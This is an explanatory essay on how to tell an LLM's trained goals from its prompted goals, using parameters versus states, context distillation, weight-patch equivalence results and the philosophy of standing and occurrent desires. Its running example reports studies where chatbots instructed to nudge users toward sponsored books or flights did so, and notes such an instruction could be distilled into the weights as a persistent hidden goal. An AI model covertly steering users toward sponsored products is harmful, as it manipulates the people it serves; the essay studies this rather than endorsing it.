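# Parameters and states as the basis for distinguishing trained goals from prompted goals

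## Trained goals, prompted goals and the proposed line between them

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. People can give an LLM a goal in two ways. Developers can train the model, which changes its weights (the numbers inside it), and a goal that it pursues because of that change is a trained goal. Someone can also write a goal into the model's context (the text it receives), which leaves the weights unchanged. If the model pursues a goal because text in its context asks for it, that is a prompted goal.

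The difference between trained and prompted goals matters to anyone who wants to know what an AI system is aiming at and how long it will keep that aim, but it is harder to state well than it looks. One proposal distinguishes them using parameters and states. Roughly, parameters are quantities that all runs of a system share, and states are quantities that belong to a single run. Philosophers of mind draw a similar-looking distinction between standing desires, which a person has even when they aren't active in the mind, and occurrent desires, which are active now.

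### Weights, tokens and context

LLMs work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) gives a rough rate of 0.75 English words per token. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe how an LLM processes these tokens. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) refines the result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

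The layers do this revising with numbers called weights and produce other numbers, called activations, along the way. Goldstein and Levinstein describe activations as "temporary, computation-specific states of the network" and contrast them with the more permanent weights, which encode what the model has learned.

The context is all the text that the model receives for one such calculation, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the limit for GPT-5 is 272,000 tokens of input, or about 200,000 words at the rate above. Developers usually begin the context with a system prompt, which contains instructions on the model's role and rules that users typically do not see. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is several hundred lines long. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), an agent program puts the system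 prompt at the start of the context for every calculation in a session. The program must do this because the weights keep no trace of the previous calculation.

Training changes the weights. Developers first feed the model the beginnings of existing texts, compare its predictions with the real continuations, and adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error (gradient descent). In a second phase, fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make the model's higher-rated responses more probable. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the tokens and activations keep changing.

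### A model trained to be concise and told to sell

The running example comes from two separate experiments. The trained goal comes from *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more probable, to shorten the answers of models that reason at length before they reply. The model produced 16 responses to each question. A correct response earned a reward, but any response over a fixed length, such as 4,000 tokens, earned nothing. After 450 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, gave answers more than 70% shorter without losing accuracy and without needing to be asked for brevity.

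The prompted goal comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Across two studies, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the experimenters had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. In one group, the chatbot listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of participants picked one. In another, the only change was an explicit instruction to the model to nudge people towards sponsored titles, and 61.2% picked one. The result held across all five frontier models in the study, without any retraining.

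A model can have both a trained goal and a prompted one. For example, it might be trained to be concise and then instructed by a bookseller to promote sponsored titles. Which numbers in the model are different because of each goal?

| Comparison, up to the first token of the reply | Weights | Tokens in the context | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, before and after training for brevity | Differ | Same | Differ |
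| Same trained model, with and without the sales instruction | Same | Differ | Differ |

Activations, shown in the last column, differ in both rows because they depend on both the weights and the tokens. A change in activations alone is therefore not enough to identify which kind of goal produced it. Once the reply is under way, the contexts in the first row also differ, because each new token is added to the text that the model works from.

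The sales instruction also ends with the conversation unless the bookseller's software supplies it again, whereas the tendency to brevity remains until somebody changes the weights. Liu and colleagues made such a change in one variant, selectively merging the original weights with the trained ones. This recovered accuracy lost through training on a small dataset, while still cutting output by 47%.

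Prompted goals can also give way to other text in the conversation. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested models whose system prompt carried a soft cue to favour a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens, the rate of sponsored recommendations across ten open-source models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A prompt can override a trained tendency too, since a user who asks the concise model for a long essay may well get one.

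### What counts as a goal

In the thin sense of "goal" used here, a system has a goal to the extent that treating its outputs as ways of bringing about some result explains and predicts its choices better than the alternatives do. This definition leaves open whether machines have minds. To decide whether LLMs have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein apply a similar test, asking whether the outputs of LLMs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find the evidence inconclusive.

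It does have content, though, because one can test it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) does this by guaranteeing the result the model is supposedly aiming for and checking whether its behaviour changes. A system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. Asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited a guess. When the user's question already contained the word, GPT-4 gave no hints and agreed that a banana was a good choice. A mere habit of talking about fruit would not predict this difference.

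Poor results are weaker evidence against a goal than they seem, since a system can fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model uses its full ability on the task, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 even on simple tasks such as building towers from at most five blocks, often because they took too few measurements. So stating a goal in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will pursue it fully, or even that the model will have much of a goal in the thin sense.

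Brevity is a less obvious example of a goal than selling, and a sceptic could call it a style. Under the thin notion, this is a question about prediction. Liu and colleagues report that during training the model's token use first fell sharply, but its answers later grew again until they filled the permitted length. "Answer correctly within the limit" therefore predicts the outcome better than "be as short as possible". "Concise" is an adequate label, but training may instil a different goal from the one the developers would name.

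### Why weights against context is not enough

The obvious way to separate the two goals is by location, since the tendency to brevity is in the weights and the sales pitch is in the context. The policy definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draw the same line. They count weights as part of the AI model and exclude prompts, because prompts are inputs and are not made of parameters. The system prompt is somewhat harder to classify, because it is an input to the model, but the paper allows that a system prompt stored in a deployment's configuration can be a core component of the wider system.

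The larger difficulty is that engineers can move content from the prompt into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a technique called context distillation, which trains a model to match, without a prompt, the outputs it gave with one. Developers have a practical reason to do this, since a long prompt takes up room in the context window and uses computation every time. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, show that developers can write instructions into the weights this way and later overwrite them with new ones.

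Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. A "student" model answers a question without the prompt, and a "teacher" model that has the prompt assigns its own probabilities to each token of that answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights to shrink the gap between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a system prompt written for medical questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, rose from 59.4% to 66.4%. After distillation, it reached 76.3% without the prompt. Because the student outperformed the prompted model, the procedure must have done more than copy an instruction from the prompt into the weights. Still, the bookseller could apply the same procedure to the sales instruction and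 expect a model that pushes sponsored titles without being prompted to, which would turn a prompted goal into a trained one.

Distillation would move the sales goal from the model's states to its parameters. It would also make the goal present in every conversation, rather than only in those that contained the instruction. This second change seems to be the one people care about, and a distinction based on location captures it only incidentally.

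A mathematical result makes the same point from the other side. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that in a simple transformer block (the layer design behind most LLMs) a calculation with a context gives exactly the same output as one without it, provided that one modifies the MLP's weights in the right way. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs in current use. The core of it is short. Let W be a weight matrix, z the list of numbers that reaches it without the context, and z′ the list that reaches it with the context. Add to W the patch

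ΔW = W(z′ − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Since zᵀz = ‖z‖², applying the patched matrix to z gives Wz + W(z′ − z) = Wz′, the result the context would have produced. A further patch to a scaling factor accounts for the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP. In tests on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the patched models run without the prompt matched the original models run with it almost perfectly.

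The bookseller's instruction could therefore be expressed entirely as a patch to the weights. It would be odd to conclude that the bookseller had trained the model, since the patch depends on the current token and Goldwaser and colleagues recompute it for every new one. They also need a calculation with the full context to find the patch, so their result redescribes the effect of a prompt but doesn't make the prompt unnecessary. The redescription is still a problem for distinguishing trained goals from prompted goals by location, because the patch is in the weights but lasts only as long as something in the context would.

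### The proposal in four claims

The proposed replacement begins from the idea of an episode, a stretch of operation that starts from a reset, such as one conversation or one run of a task. A parameter has the same value in every episode of a given class, whatever happens within any one of them. A state returns to a starting value when an episode begins and then depends on that episode's inputs. Machine-learning engineers ordinarily use "parameter" as another word for "weight", so the proposal narrows a familiar term, and the narrowing is deliberate. It comes to four claims:

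1. Sharing: what makes a quantity a parameter or a state is whether episodes share its value, wherever the machine stores it.
2. Sorting: parameters carry trained goals, and states carry prompted goals.
3. Analogy: goals that parameters carry correspond to standing desires, and goals that states carry correspond to occurrent desires.
4. Significance: the difference between parameters and states bears on which goals are the system's own.

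These are not the doctrine of any school of thought. Goldstein and Levinstein's contrast between temporary activations and more permanent weights is close to the first two, but they use it to say which part of a network might represent the world. The philosopher David Chalmers has offered a mapping close to the third.

Any one of the four claims could be false while the other three were true, so they don't have to be accepted or rejected together. But claim 1 contains a definition that the other claims use, and changing it would change what they mean.

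Claim 1 would fail if storage were the right test. The line could still separate trained goals from prompted goals, and the analogy and the significance could still hold. The next section defines parameters and states, which this claim depends on. The section on state-space models discusses whether those definitions hold for models that compress all their previous input into a state of fixed size.

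Claim 2 could fail because of claim 1. Suppose the bookseller puts the same sales instruction at the start of every conversation. The instruction never varies across those episodes, so it is a parameter by the test of sharing, but the goal it produces is a prompted one. The section on cases where sharing and storage disagree discusses this problem. The section on recurrent networks that learn while their weights stay fixed tests claim 2 against the opposite case, in which systems acquire new behaviour in their states.

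As for claim 3, a trained goal may be active in every sentence the concise model writes. If being active makes a desire occurrent, a goal carried by parameters can be occurrent, and the analogy fails even though the sorting is correct. Two sections discuss this, one on standing and occurrent desires in people and one on whether these map onto trained and prompted goals.

Claim 4 might be false even if everything before it were true. A sudden wish for coffee is no less a person's own than a lifelong wish to be a good parent, so even if trained and prompted goals matched standing and occurrent desires perfectly, that would not show which goals are the system's own. Ownership needs a separate argument, and the section on which goals are the system's own covers possible ones.

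## What makes a quantity a parameter or a state

To apply the distinction, one first has to say which episodes one is comparing and what happens between them. Let e number the episodes of a class and t the steps within an episode, where a step might be one token for a chatbot or one minute for a heater. At each step an input x(e,t) arrives, and the system updates its state h by a rule f:

h(e,0) = h₀

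h(e,t) = f(h(e,t−1), x(e,t); θ)

The state h has the label e because its value can differ between episodes, and the parameter θ has no such label because all episodes share its value. The system's output at each step may depend on h, x and θ.

The starting value h₀ also has no label e, so it is a parameter. An input is neither a parameter nor a state when it arrives, and it can affect later steps only by changing h. For a chatbot, the inputs include the model's own tokens. Some quantities fit neither definition, such as a counter of all the tokens a server has ever processed, which changes during an episode and keeps its value into the next one.

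### A transformer's state

A recurrent network, which carries a state of fixed size from each step to the next, fits these equations by design. A transformer seems not to, because it consults all the earlier tokens and keeps no running summary of them. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, showed that it fits all the same. When a transformer reads a token, each self-attention layer computes three vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The layer adds the key and the value to the ones it holds from earlier tokens, and this growing collection is the key–value cache. It then compares the query with every key in the cache to settle how much of each value to take in. With K and V for the lists of keys and values at one layer, the update is

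K(t) = K(t−1) with the new row k(t), and V(t) = V(t−1) with the new row v(t)

The key-value cache is therefore the transformer's state, h. It is empty when a conversation begins, gains one row per token at each layer, and depends only on the weights and that conversation's tokens. The weights that turn tokens into queries, keys and values are part of the parameters, θ. Activations that the model discards after producing a token are not part of h, since no later step can use them.

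Programs keep the cache mainly to save computation, and Oren and colleagues note that their argument also holds for programs that recompute the keys and values each time. A server can delete the cache between two messages and rebuild it from the transcript, and the conversation continues from the same state, so the state is not tied to a particular region of memory. A cache with a size limit is still a state, because it empties between conversations. When Oren and colleagues capped the cache and dropped the entry with the least attention whenever it overflowed, their models predicted the text of books almost as well with 512 entries as with 4,096.

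In the bookseller's case, the sales instruction leaves rows in the cache and, through self-attention, affects the rows of every later token. A conversation that starts without the instruction has no such rows.

### A heater with a default and a request

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a heater whose output is

u = k(g − x)

where x is the room temperature, g is the target and k sets how strongly the heater responds. Suppose k = 0.5 and the factory default for the target is 20 degrees. Each time someone switches the heater on, a new episode begins and the target returns to 20. A user now asks for 23. With the room at 18 degrees, the output is 0.5 × (23 − 18) = 2.5. The next day somebody else switches the heater on, again at 18 degrees and without making a request, and the output is 0.5 × (20 − 18) = 1.0.

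The current target g is a state, with the update rule "keep the old target unless a request arrives". The strength k and the default target of 20 are parameters. We can't tell from a single reading whether a state or a parameter is responsible for the output. A heater with a factory default of 23 would also give 2.5 at 18 degrees, and so would one with a target of 20 and k = 1.25. We could detect the different default only after a reset. We could detect the different k by taking readings at other temperatures. At 20 degrees, a target of 23 gives an output of 1.5 when k = 0.5, while a target of 20 gives zero for any k. Not every parameter is a goal, since changing k alters how hard the heater works towards its target but doesn't change the target.

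A system can also learn a default. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li et al., 2023) describes a network that trains some of its weights on each image it has to classify. The network starts from a value W₀, which can itself be learned from the whole training set. It then takes T steps of gradient descent on the task of reconstructing pieces of the image, and uses the resulting weights, W_T, to classify the image. It starts from W₀ again for the next image, so W₀ is a parameter and W_T is a state, although engineers would call both weights.

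Reinforcement learning researchers call an agent "goal-conditioned" if, like the heater, it takes its target as an input. Such agents often rely on a value function V(s; θ), which estimates the reward still to come from situation s. (Researchers call s the state, but it describes the agent's situation in its environment and is not the h defined above.) If the agent has only one goal, that goal is implicit in θ. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) made the goal a separate input, V(s, g; θ), so that one set of parameters could serve many goals. In one experiment they trained the function on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The training had included the fourth room's locations as situations, but never as goals.

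Whoever runs such an agent can therefore give it a goal it never had in training without changing θ, and the goal lasts for the episode. The agent's ability to pursue that goal still comes from θ, much as an LLM's ability to follow instructions comes from training. Schaul and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of where goals come from.

### Resetting and swapping

The definition suggests two experiments. One is to reset the state and leave everything else unchanged. If the system then drops a goal, the goal depended on the state. If it keeps the goal, either a parameter maintains it or the inputs have supplied it again. After a reset, the heater falls back from 2.5 to 1.0. Emptying a chatbot's cache should likewise end the sales pitch but not the brevity.

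The other experiment is to exchange the complete states of two copies of the same system, running in different episodes, and check whether their goals change places. Say a user has asked heater A for 23 degrees and nobody has touched heater B. At 18 degrees their outputs are 2.5 and 1.0, and after the swap they are 1.0 and 2.5. Similarly, exchanging the caches of two conversations on one LLM should move the sales pitch from one customer to the other. If the software rebuilds its caches from the transcripts, one has to exchange the transcripts too. The swap is useful because it shows the goal appearing in the other copy, while a reset only shows it disappearing, which could also happen if the reset damaged the system.

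The two copies must have the same parameters, because otherwise the result of a swap depends on how the engineer chose to store the target. Suppose heater A has a factory default of 20, heater B has a default of 23, and no user has adjusted either. If each heater stores its current target, exchanging the stored values changes A's target to 23. But an engineer could build heaters that behave the same way and store only the user's adjustment, which starts at 0. Exchanging two zeros changes nothing. This choice doesn't affect the result when the copies have the same parameters. If both defaults are 20, a user's request for 23 moves to the other heater whether it is stored as "23" or as "+3".

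In an LLM, the weights compute the keys and values in the cache, so a swap between the concise model and the original it came from would mix the effects of training with those of the conversation.

### Precedents in statistics

The statisticians Neyman and Scott (1948) made a similar distinction in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. They considered infinite sequences of observations whose probability laws contain unknown quantities. They called an unknown "structural" if it appears in the laws of infinitely many observations, and "incidental" if it appears in the laws of only finitely many.

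Two of their examples use almost the same formula. In one, astronomers measure the velocity of a single star on many photographic plates. The velocity is constant but the precision varies from plate to plate, so the mean is structural and the standard errors are incidental. In the other, a single apparatus measures many different things. The precision is constant but the means vary, so the standard error is structural and the means are incidental. Whether an unknown is structural depends on how widely the observations share it, not on whether it is a mean or a standard error. The same criterion separates parameters from states in claim 1.

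The classification also affects what anyone can learn from data. With a suitable method, more and more series of measurements can pin down a structural parameter, but not an incidental one, because only a few observations bear on it. Poor knowledge of the incidental parameters can even spoil estimates of the structural ones. In the example of the single apparatus, Neyman and Scott showed that with n measurements of each thing, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance σ² settles at

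((n − 1)/n) × σ²

With two measurements of each thing, that is half the true value, however many things the apparatus measures. Estimating a model's trained tendencies from many very short conversations may carry a similar risk, since each conversation also has a state that a few lines of text reveal only poorly.

Hierarchical models, in which each unit of data has hidden variables of its own and all units depend on some common ones, contain the same division. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2012) defines local variables as those associated with a single unit of data and global variables as those that the entire data set shares. Hoffman, Blei and colleagues (2012), in *Stochastic Variational Inference*, make the criterion exact. Writing β for the global variables, and xₙ and zₙ for the observation and local variables of unit n, they assume that the joint probability splits into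 one global term and one term per unit (leaving out some fixed constants):

p(x, z, β) = p(β) × p(x₁, z₁ | β) × … × p(x_N, z_N | β)

Given β, the other units therefore provide no further information about unit n. In a model of a newspaper archive, for example, the topics that recur across all the articles are global, and the proportions of those topics in each article are local.

Resetting the state makes episodes independent in the same way that units are. Given θ and its own inputs, an episode's outputs are statistically independent of what happened in any other episode. If a chatbot that was supposedly reset uses a customer's name from last week, and nobody has told it the name again, then something survived the reset. Unlike h, though, an incidental parameter keeps one value throughout its series.

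Whether a quantity is shared or local depends on what one chooses as the unit, so a description of a quantity as shared should specify which units share it. Sun and colleagues treat a single image as a data set whose items are the image's patches. Their weights W_T are shared across the patches of an image but local to that image.

### Slow and fast weights

Some neural networks contain both slow and fast weights. In *Sparse Meta Networks for Sequential Adaptation* (Munkhdalai, 2020), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of slow weights and by a matrix of fast weights, then adds the results. All tasks share the slow weights, which change gradually through gradient descent. A second network generates the fast weights from the gradients of recent errors, and the fast weights specialise in the current task.

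Fast weights change more quickly than slow weights, but they are states only if they also reset at the start of each episode. Munkhdalai sets the fast weights to zero once, at the start, and they then accumulate from task to task because the network gets no signal that the task has changed. In a card-sorting test, an agent sorted 16 cards per episode under a rule that changed without warning. If the episode is those 16 cards, the fast weights are neither states nor parameters, since they change with what happens during an episode and carry over to the next. They are states only if we count the whole stream of cards as a single episode.

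The slow weights aren't parameters during this process either, because they change at every third step. For the same reason, no network's weights are parameters while it is being trained. For the concise model, θ is constant across a class of episodes only if they are all conversations with one version of the weights, such as the version after the last training step.

### Whether the line is only notation

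One objection is that all of this depends on how one chooses to write the equations. Any parameter can become a state with a single change. Define a larger state H = (h, θ) and let the update rule copy θ forward unchanged:

H(e,t) = (f(h(e,t−1), x(e,t); θ), θ)

Now θ is part of the state, though it never changes. Researchers sometimes define the state this broadly. In *Finding online neural update rules by learning to remember*, Gregor (2020) studied networks that learn the rules for updating their own weights. He describes the weights and activations together as the state of a larger recurrent network, in which the coefficients of the update rules take the usual role of weights.

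The conversion also works in the other direction, since one can absorb any constant input into the function. With the target at 23, the heater's formula becomes 11.5 − 0.5x, and the target no longer appears separately. Schaul and colleagues mention that their design likewise reduces to an ordinary value function if there is only one goal. For LLMs, the patches described earlier express a prompt's effect as a change to the weights. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many patches would produce the same output, so the choice among them is also a choice of description.

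Those exact patches generally differ from token to token, while parameters do not. That difference isn't enough to tell them apart, because a prompt's effect can also be approximated by fixed values, or in some designs expressed exactly. Dherin and colleagues computed a single fixed patch for a whole context, choosing the one that best matched the exact patches for a sample of up to 100 query tokens. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the fixed patch reproduced the context's effect more closely as the sample grew, even for tokens outside the sample. Models with linearised attention, which replaces part of the self-attention calculation with simpler arithmetic, need no approximation. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) shows how to convert a prompt exactly into extra bias terms (constants that a layer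 adds to its result), though it could not in general write the prompt into the existing weights.

The better reply is that the definitions concern what happens across a class of episodes, and rewriting an equation leaves that unchanged. The copied θ is not a state, because no input in any episode moves it. The absorbed 23 is not a parameter, because the next episode needs a different formula. Here is the heater in three notations:

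| How one writes the heater | Before the reset | After the reset | Output at 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target as a state | g = 23 | g = 20 | 2.5, then 1.0 |
| Everything as a state: (k, default, g) | (0.5, 20, 23) | (0.5, 20, 20) | 2.5, then 1.0 |
| Target absorbed into the formula | u = 11.5 − 0.5x | u = 10 − 0.5x | 2.5, then 1.0 |

The reset undoes the user's request in every row but doesn't change k or the default. The same reply works for prompts. Suppose the bookseller's software replaces the sales instruction with a fixed patch to the weights. If the software removes the patch after each conversation, the patch is a state, even though it changes the weights. If the software keeps the patch in place for every later customer, the patch is a parameter, and the sales goal persists as a trained goal would.

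The reply requires a fixed class of episodes. If users ask for 23 in every episode of the class, the target never varies and counts as a parameter, just as Schaul and colleagues' single goal becomes part of the function. The class therefore has to include episodes that could happen as well as those that did. In a holiday home where nobody touches the controls, the target is 20 in every actual episode, but it is still a state because a request would change it. Which episodes count as possible is partly a matter of judgement. A later section discusses the hard case, a prompt that the software places before every conversation.

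Whether a quantity resets can also depend on people and software outside the model. The same patch is a state if the bookseller's software removes it after the conversation and a parameter if the software leaves it in place, even though the patched model is identical during the conversation. This dependence helps in predicting how long a goal will last, since the operator's routine partly determines that. It is more awkward for claim 4, because it seems odd that what someone else's software does after the conversation should affect how much a goal is the system's own.

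## Standing and occurrent desires in philosophy of mind

Most of what a person wants isn't on their mind at any given moment. Someone who has wanted for years to learn Portuguese still wants to while asleep or filling in a tax return, but the desire is then standing rather than occurrent. Claim 3 borrows these terms, so it depends on what makes a desire active, and philosophers have given several incompatible answers.

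The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates the difference between standing and occurrent desires with Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets a pair. During that time, the desire only occasionally leads him to think about skates or do anything about them. An occurrent desire needn't control what a person does. Someone who is making breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to go back to bed, even though they are acting on their desire to get things done.

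William Alston drew the same contrast in a 1967 encyclopedia article on motivation, where he called wants latent or aroused. Alvin Goldman used the terms "standing" and "occurrent" in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), and one of his examples was forgetting to buy the cheese he wanted. A shopper who does this still wants the cheese, as his annoyance when he gets home will show, but the want was inactive when he could have acted on it. *Dormant and active emotional states* (Stout, 2022) quotes Goldman's claim that standing wants "can affect action only by becoming activated". Goldman also thought that a standing want becomes active by manifesting itself in a further, occurrent want. This is more controversial, because it implies that the shopper who remembers the cheese has two wants instead of one.

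### Four accounts of "occurrent"

Bartlett (2017) points out in *Occurrent states* that philosophers often appeal to the distinction but rarely explain it. He finds that they commonly assume one of two accounts, and he rejects both.

The simpler of these accounts is that a desire is occurrent when it is conscious. This could mean just that the person notices the desire, or it could mean that desiring has a felt quality that is part of the person's experience, as seeing red does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this stronger version may suit philosophers who think that desires consist of pleasures, or of things seeming good.

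The stronger version has trouble even with ordinary conscious desires. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, considers someone who crosses the street to buy groceries. The person wants to cross, and is presumably conscious of wanting to, but it isn't clear that wanting to cross a street feels like anything.

Both versions of the distinction fail if a desire can influence what someone does without their knowledge. Alfred Mele's example is a boy who acts out of spite but isn't conscious of his spite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which someone's desire for a new inkstand makes them clumsily break the old one without ever affecting their thoughts or feelings. If these desires count as standing because they are unconscious, then a standing desire is influencing what the boy does, and the distinction no longer separates desires that influence behavior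 from those that don't.

The other common account is that standing states are dispositions and occurrent states are their manifestations. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right conditions. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to shatter if someone drops it. On this account, Ben's standing desire is a disposition to have episodes of actively wanting skates, and each episode is an occurrent desire.

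Bartlett's counterexample is a gullible person, who is disposed to believe what people tell her. A neighbour tells her that the bank shuts at noon, and she believes it. Her belief manifests her gullibility. An hour later she is weeding the garden with no thought of the bank. She still has the belief, and it still manifests her gullibility because its origin is the same, but it is now inactive. So a state can manifest a disposition without being occurrent.

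A defender could reply that an occurrent belief has to manifest the right disposition, a standing belief in the same thing. That deals with the gullible believer, but it leaves out occurrent states with no prior standing state, such as a sudden craving for a pastry in a shop window.

The account also assumes that nothing can be both a disposition and an occurrence. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, traced this assumption to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that when we call someone ambitious, we are describing what they would do in various situations, not reporting a hidden event inside them. From this he inferred that ambition isn't an event of any kind. Alston objected that Ryle was drawing a conclusion about the thing itself from our concept of it. People might know an electric current only as whatever shocks a finger touching the wire, and the current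 could still turn out to be a stream of particles. Similarly, we might identify a mental state purely by what the person would do, and it could still turn out to involve something going on inside them.

Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states. As Stout reports the view, a thing is active when certain of its salient properties are changing over time, and an occurrent mental state consists in such changes. For a human desire, the relevant changes would be in the brain. The spiteful boy's desire can then be occurrent even though he isn't conscious of it, and the belief about the bank can be standing even though it manifests gullibility.

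If Bartlett is right that occurrent states are processes, that is a problem for functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, makes it the kind of state it is. His companion paper, *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017), argues that a functional state, as philosophers usually conceive of it, can't be a process. Bartlett concludes that functionalists can no longer identify mental states by abstract causal roles alone. Functionalists might instead deny that occurrent states are processes.

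Alston had raised a possibility decades earlier that poses a more direct difficulty. He saw no reason why the physical basis of a disposition couldn't be a rapid cycle instead of a fixed structure. If the cycle took a ten-thousandth of a second and the person's reaction took a tenth of a second, the person would be equally ready to react at any point in the cycle. Alston didn't know of any actual examples. But if Ben's desire for skates had a basis like this, it would fluctuate constantly, even while he slept, and still be a standing desire in every sense that matters to Ben. Bartlett could say that these fluctuations aren't the salient ones, but he would then need to say which are. The natural answer is the ones that affect the rest of Ben's mind.

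The remaining account defines activity by what happens outside the desire itself. A desire is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, meaning that it is causally interacting with other mental states, or with the lower-level processes that supply the mind with information and produce behaviour. While the shopper walks past the cheese counter thinking about football, his desire for cheese isn't interacting with anything. If he remembers the cheese, the desire combines with his belief about where the counter is and causes him to turn back.

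This account suits functionalists, who hold that every desire has a causal role it would play in the right conditions. An occurrent desire is one that is playing its role now. The account also explains why the distinction is useful, since it separates a mind's current activity, made up of occurrent states, from its character, made up of standing states.

Its weakness is that it may count too much as engagement. Suppose Ben hears that the local rink is closing, and over the next week his desire for skates fades without his thinking about skates. The desire has interacted causally with a belief, but it would be strange to call it occurrent for that reason. The account probably needs to count only interactions in which the desire plays some of a desire's characteristic roles, such as directing attention, producing feelings or guiding action. This restriction brings it close to the definition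 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where occurrent desires are those "playing some role in one's psyche at the moment". From here on, "active" has this restricted sense.

### One desire or two

Suppose a desire has been standing all morning and becomes occurrent at noon. On Goldman's view, the standing desire has produced a new state. Stout argues that there is only one state, which is dormant until noon and then becomes active. His paper is mainly about emotions, but he extends the argument to beliefs and desires.

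In Stout's main example, a father is angry with his son for crashing the car. At one point the father is calmly feeding the cat, and at another he is jumping up and down on his hat. Most philosophers of emotion would say he is angry in two different senses, a view Stout traces back to at least 1899. Stout objects that a copper wire doesn't stop being conductive, or acquire a second kind of conductivity, when a current starts to flow. The father likewise keeps his original anger while he is jumping on the hat, because he would stop jumping if he lost it.

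Stout's other argument is about what dispositions are dispositions to do. A fragile glass is disposed to shatter, not to become "actively fragile", although one could describe it that way while it is shattering. Similarly, the father's anger disposes him to shout and stamp rather than to become angry. If the same is true of desires, Ben's desire for skates is a disposition to look in shop windows and put money aside, and no second desire for skates is needed between the first one and his behaviour.

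This leaves room for a desire that is active but has no visible effect. Stout uses the analogy of a car engine, which can be off, driving the car, or racing while a brick wall holds the car still. The engine's power to propel the car is the same in all three cases. A frightened person who stays outwardly calm is like the car against the wall, because the fear is active and only the effort to control it keeps it from showing. The longing for bed during breakfast seems to be a milder case.

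Stout thinks Bartlett wrongly treats a state and a process as the same thing. We can call the father's anger active because he is stamping about without saying that the anger is the stamping about. In *Occurrent States*, Steward (2018) raises a related worry about Matthew Soteriou's view that some mental states are occurrent by nature because of their role in experience. She argues that he underestimates how hard it is to explain how anything occurrent could be a state at all. The problem doesn't arise for Stout, who distinguishes the anger, which lasts, from its manifestation, which occurs.

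The best case for two states comes from what emotions feel like. Richard Wollheim observed that a dormant state, such as Hamlet's anger with his mother while his mind is elsewhere, doesn't feel like anything, whereas being in the grip of anger does. Stout replies that a single state might feel like something only when it is active. He concedes that this reply depends on one's theory of consciousness. Active and dormant anger must be different states if the felt quality of a conscious state is part of its own nature, but they can be the same state if what makes a state conscious is the person's awareness of it. Stout also assumes that dispositions are real features of the things that have them, and he accepts that his reply may not satisfy philosophers who doubt this.

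His view is easier to accept for desires than for emotions, because many active desires, such as the desire to cross the street, have little or no felt quality to explain. If his view is correct, "standing" and "occurrent" name two conditions that one desire can be in at different times, rather than two kinds of desire, and it makes sense to ask whether a desire is standing or occurrent only at a particular time.

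### Having a desire and being disposed to acquire one

A standing desire differs from a readiness to form a desire, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two office workers are thinking about a spreadsheet at eleven in the morning. One has wanted soup for lunch since she got up. The other hasn't thought about lunch but would want soup if he smelled it. Neither has an occurrent desire for soup, and both would have one if they walked past the canteen. But only the first already wants soup. If she hears that the canteen has run out, she will be disappointed, while he may not care.

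Stout makes this distinction for emotions by separating first-order from second-order dispositions. Being angry with someone is a first-order disposition to express anger, while being irascible is a second-order disposition to become angry. Othello's character disposed him to become jealous, but he wasn't jealous of Desdemona until he had acquired that further state. Stout says he would be terrified if brain-eating zombies attacked him in large numbers, but that doesn't mean he is afraid of them now.

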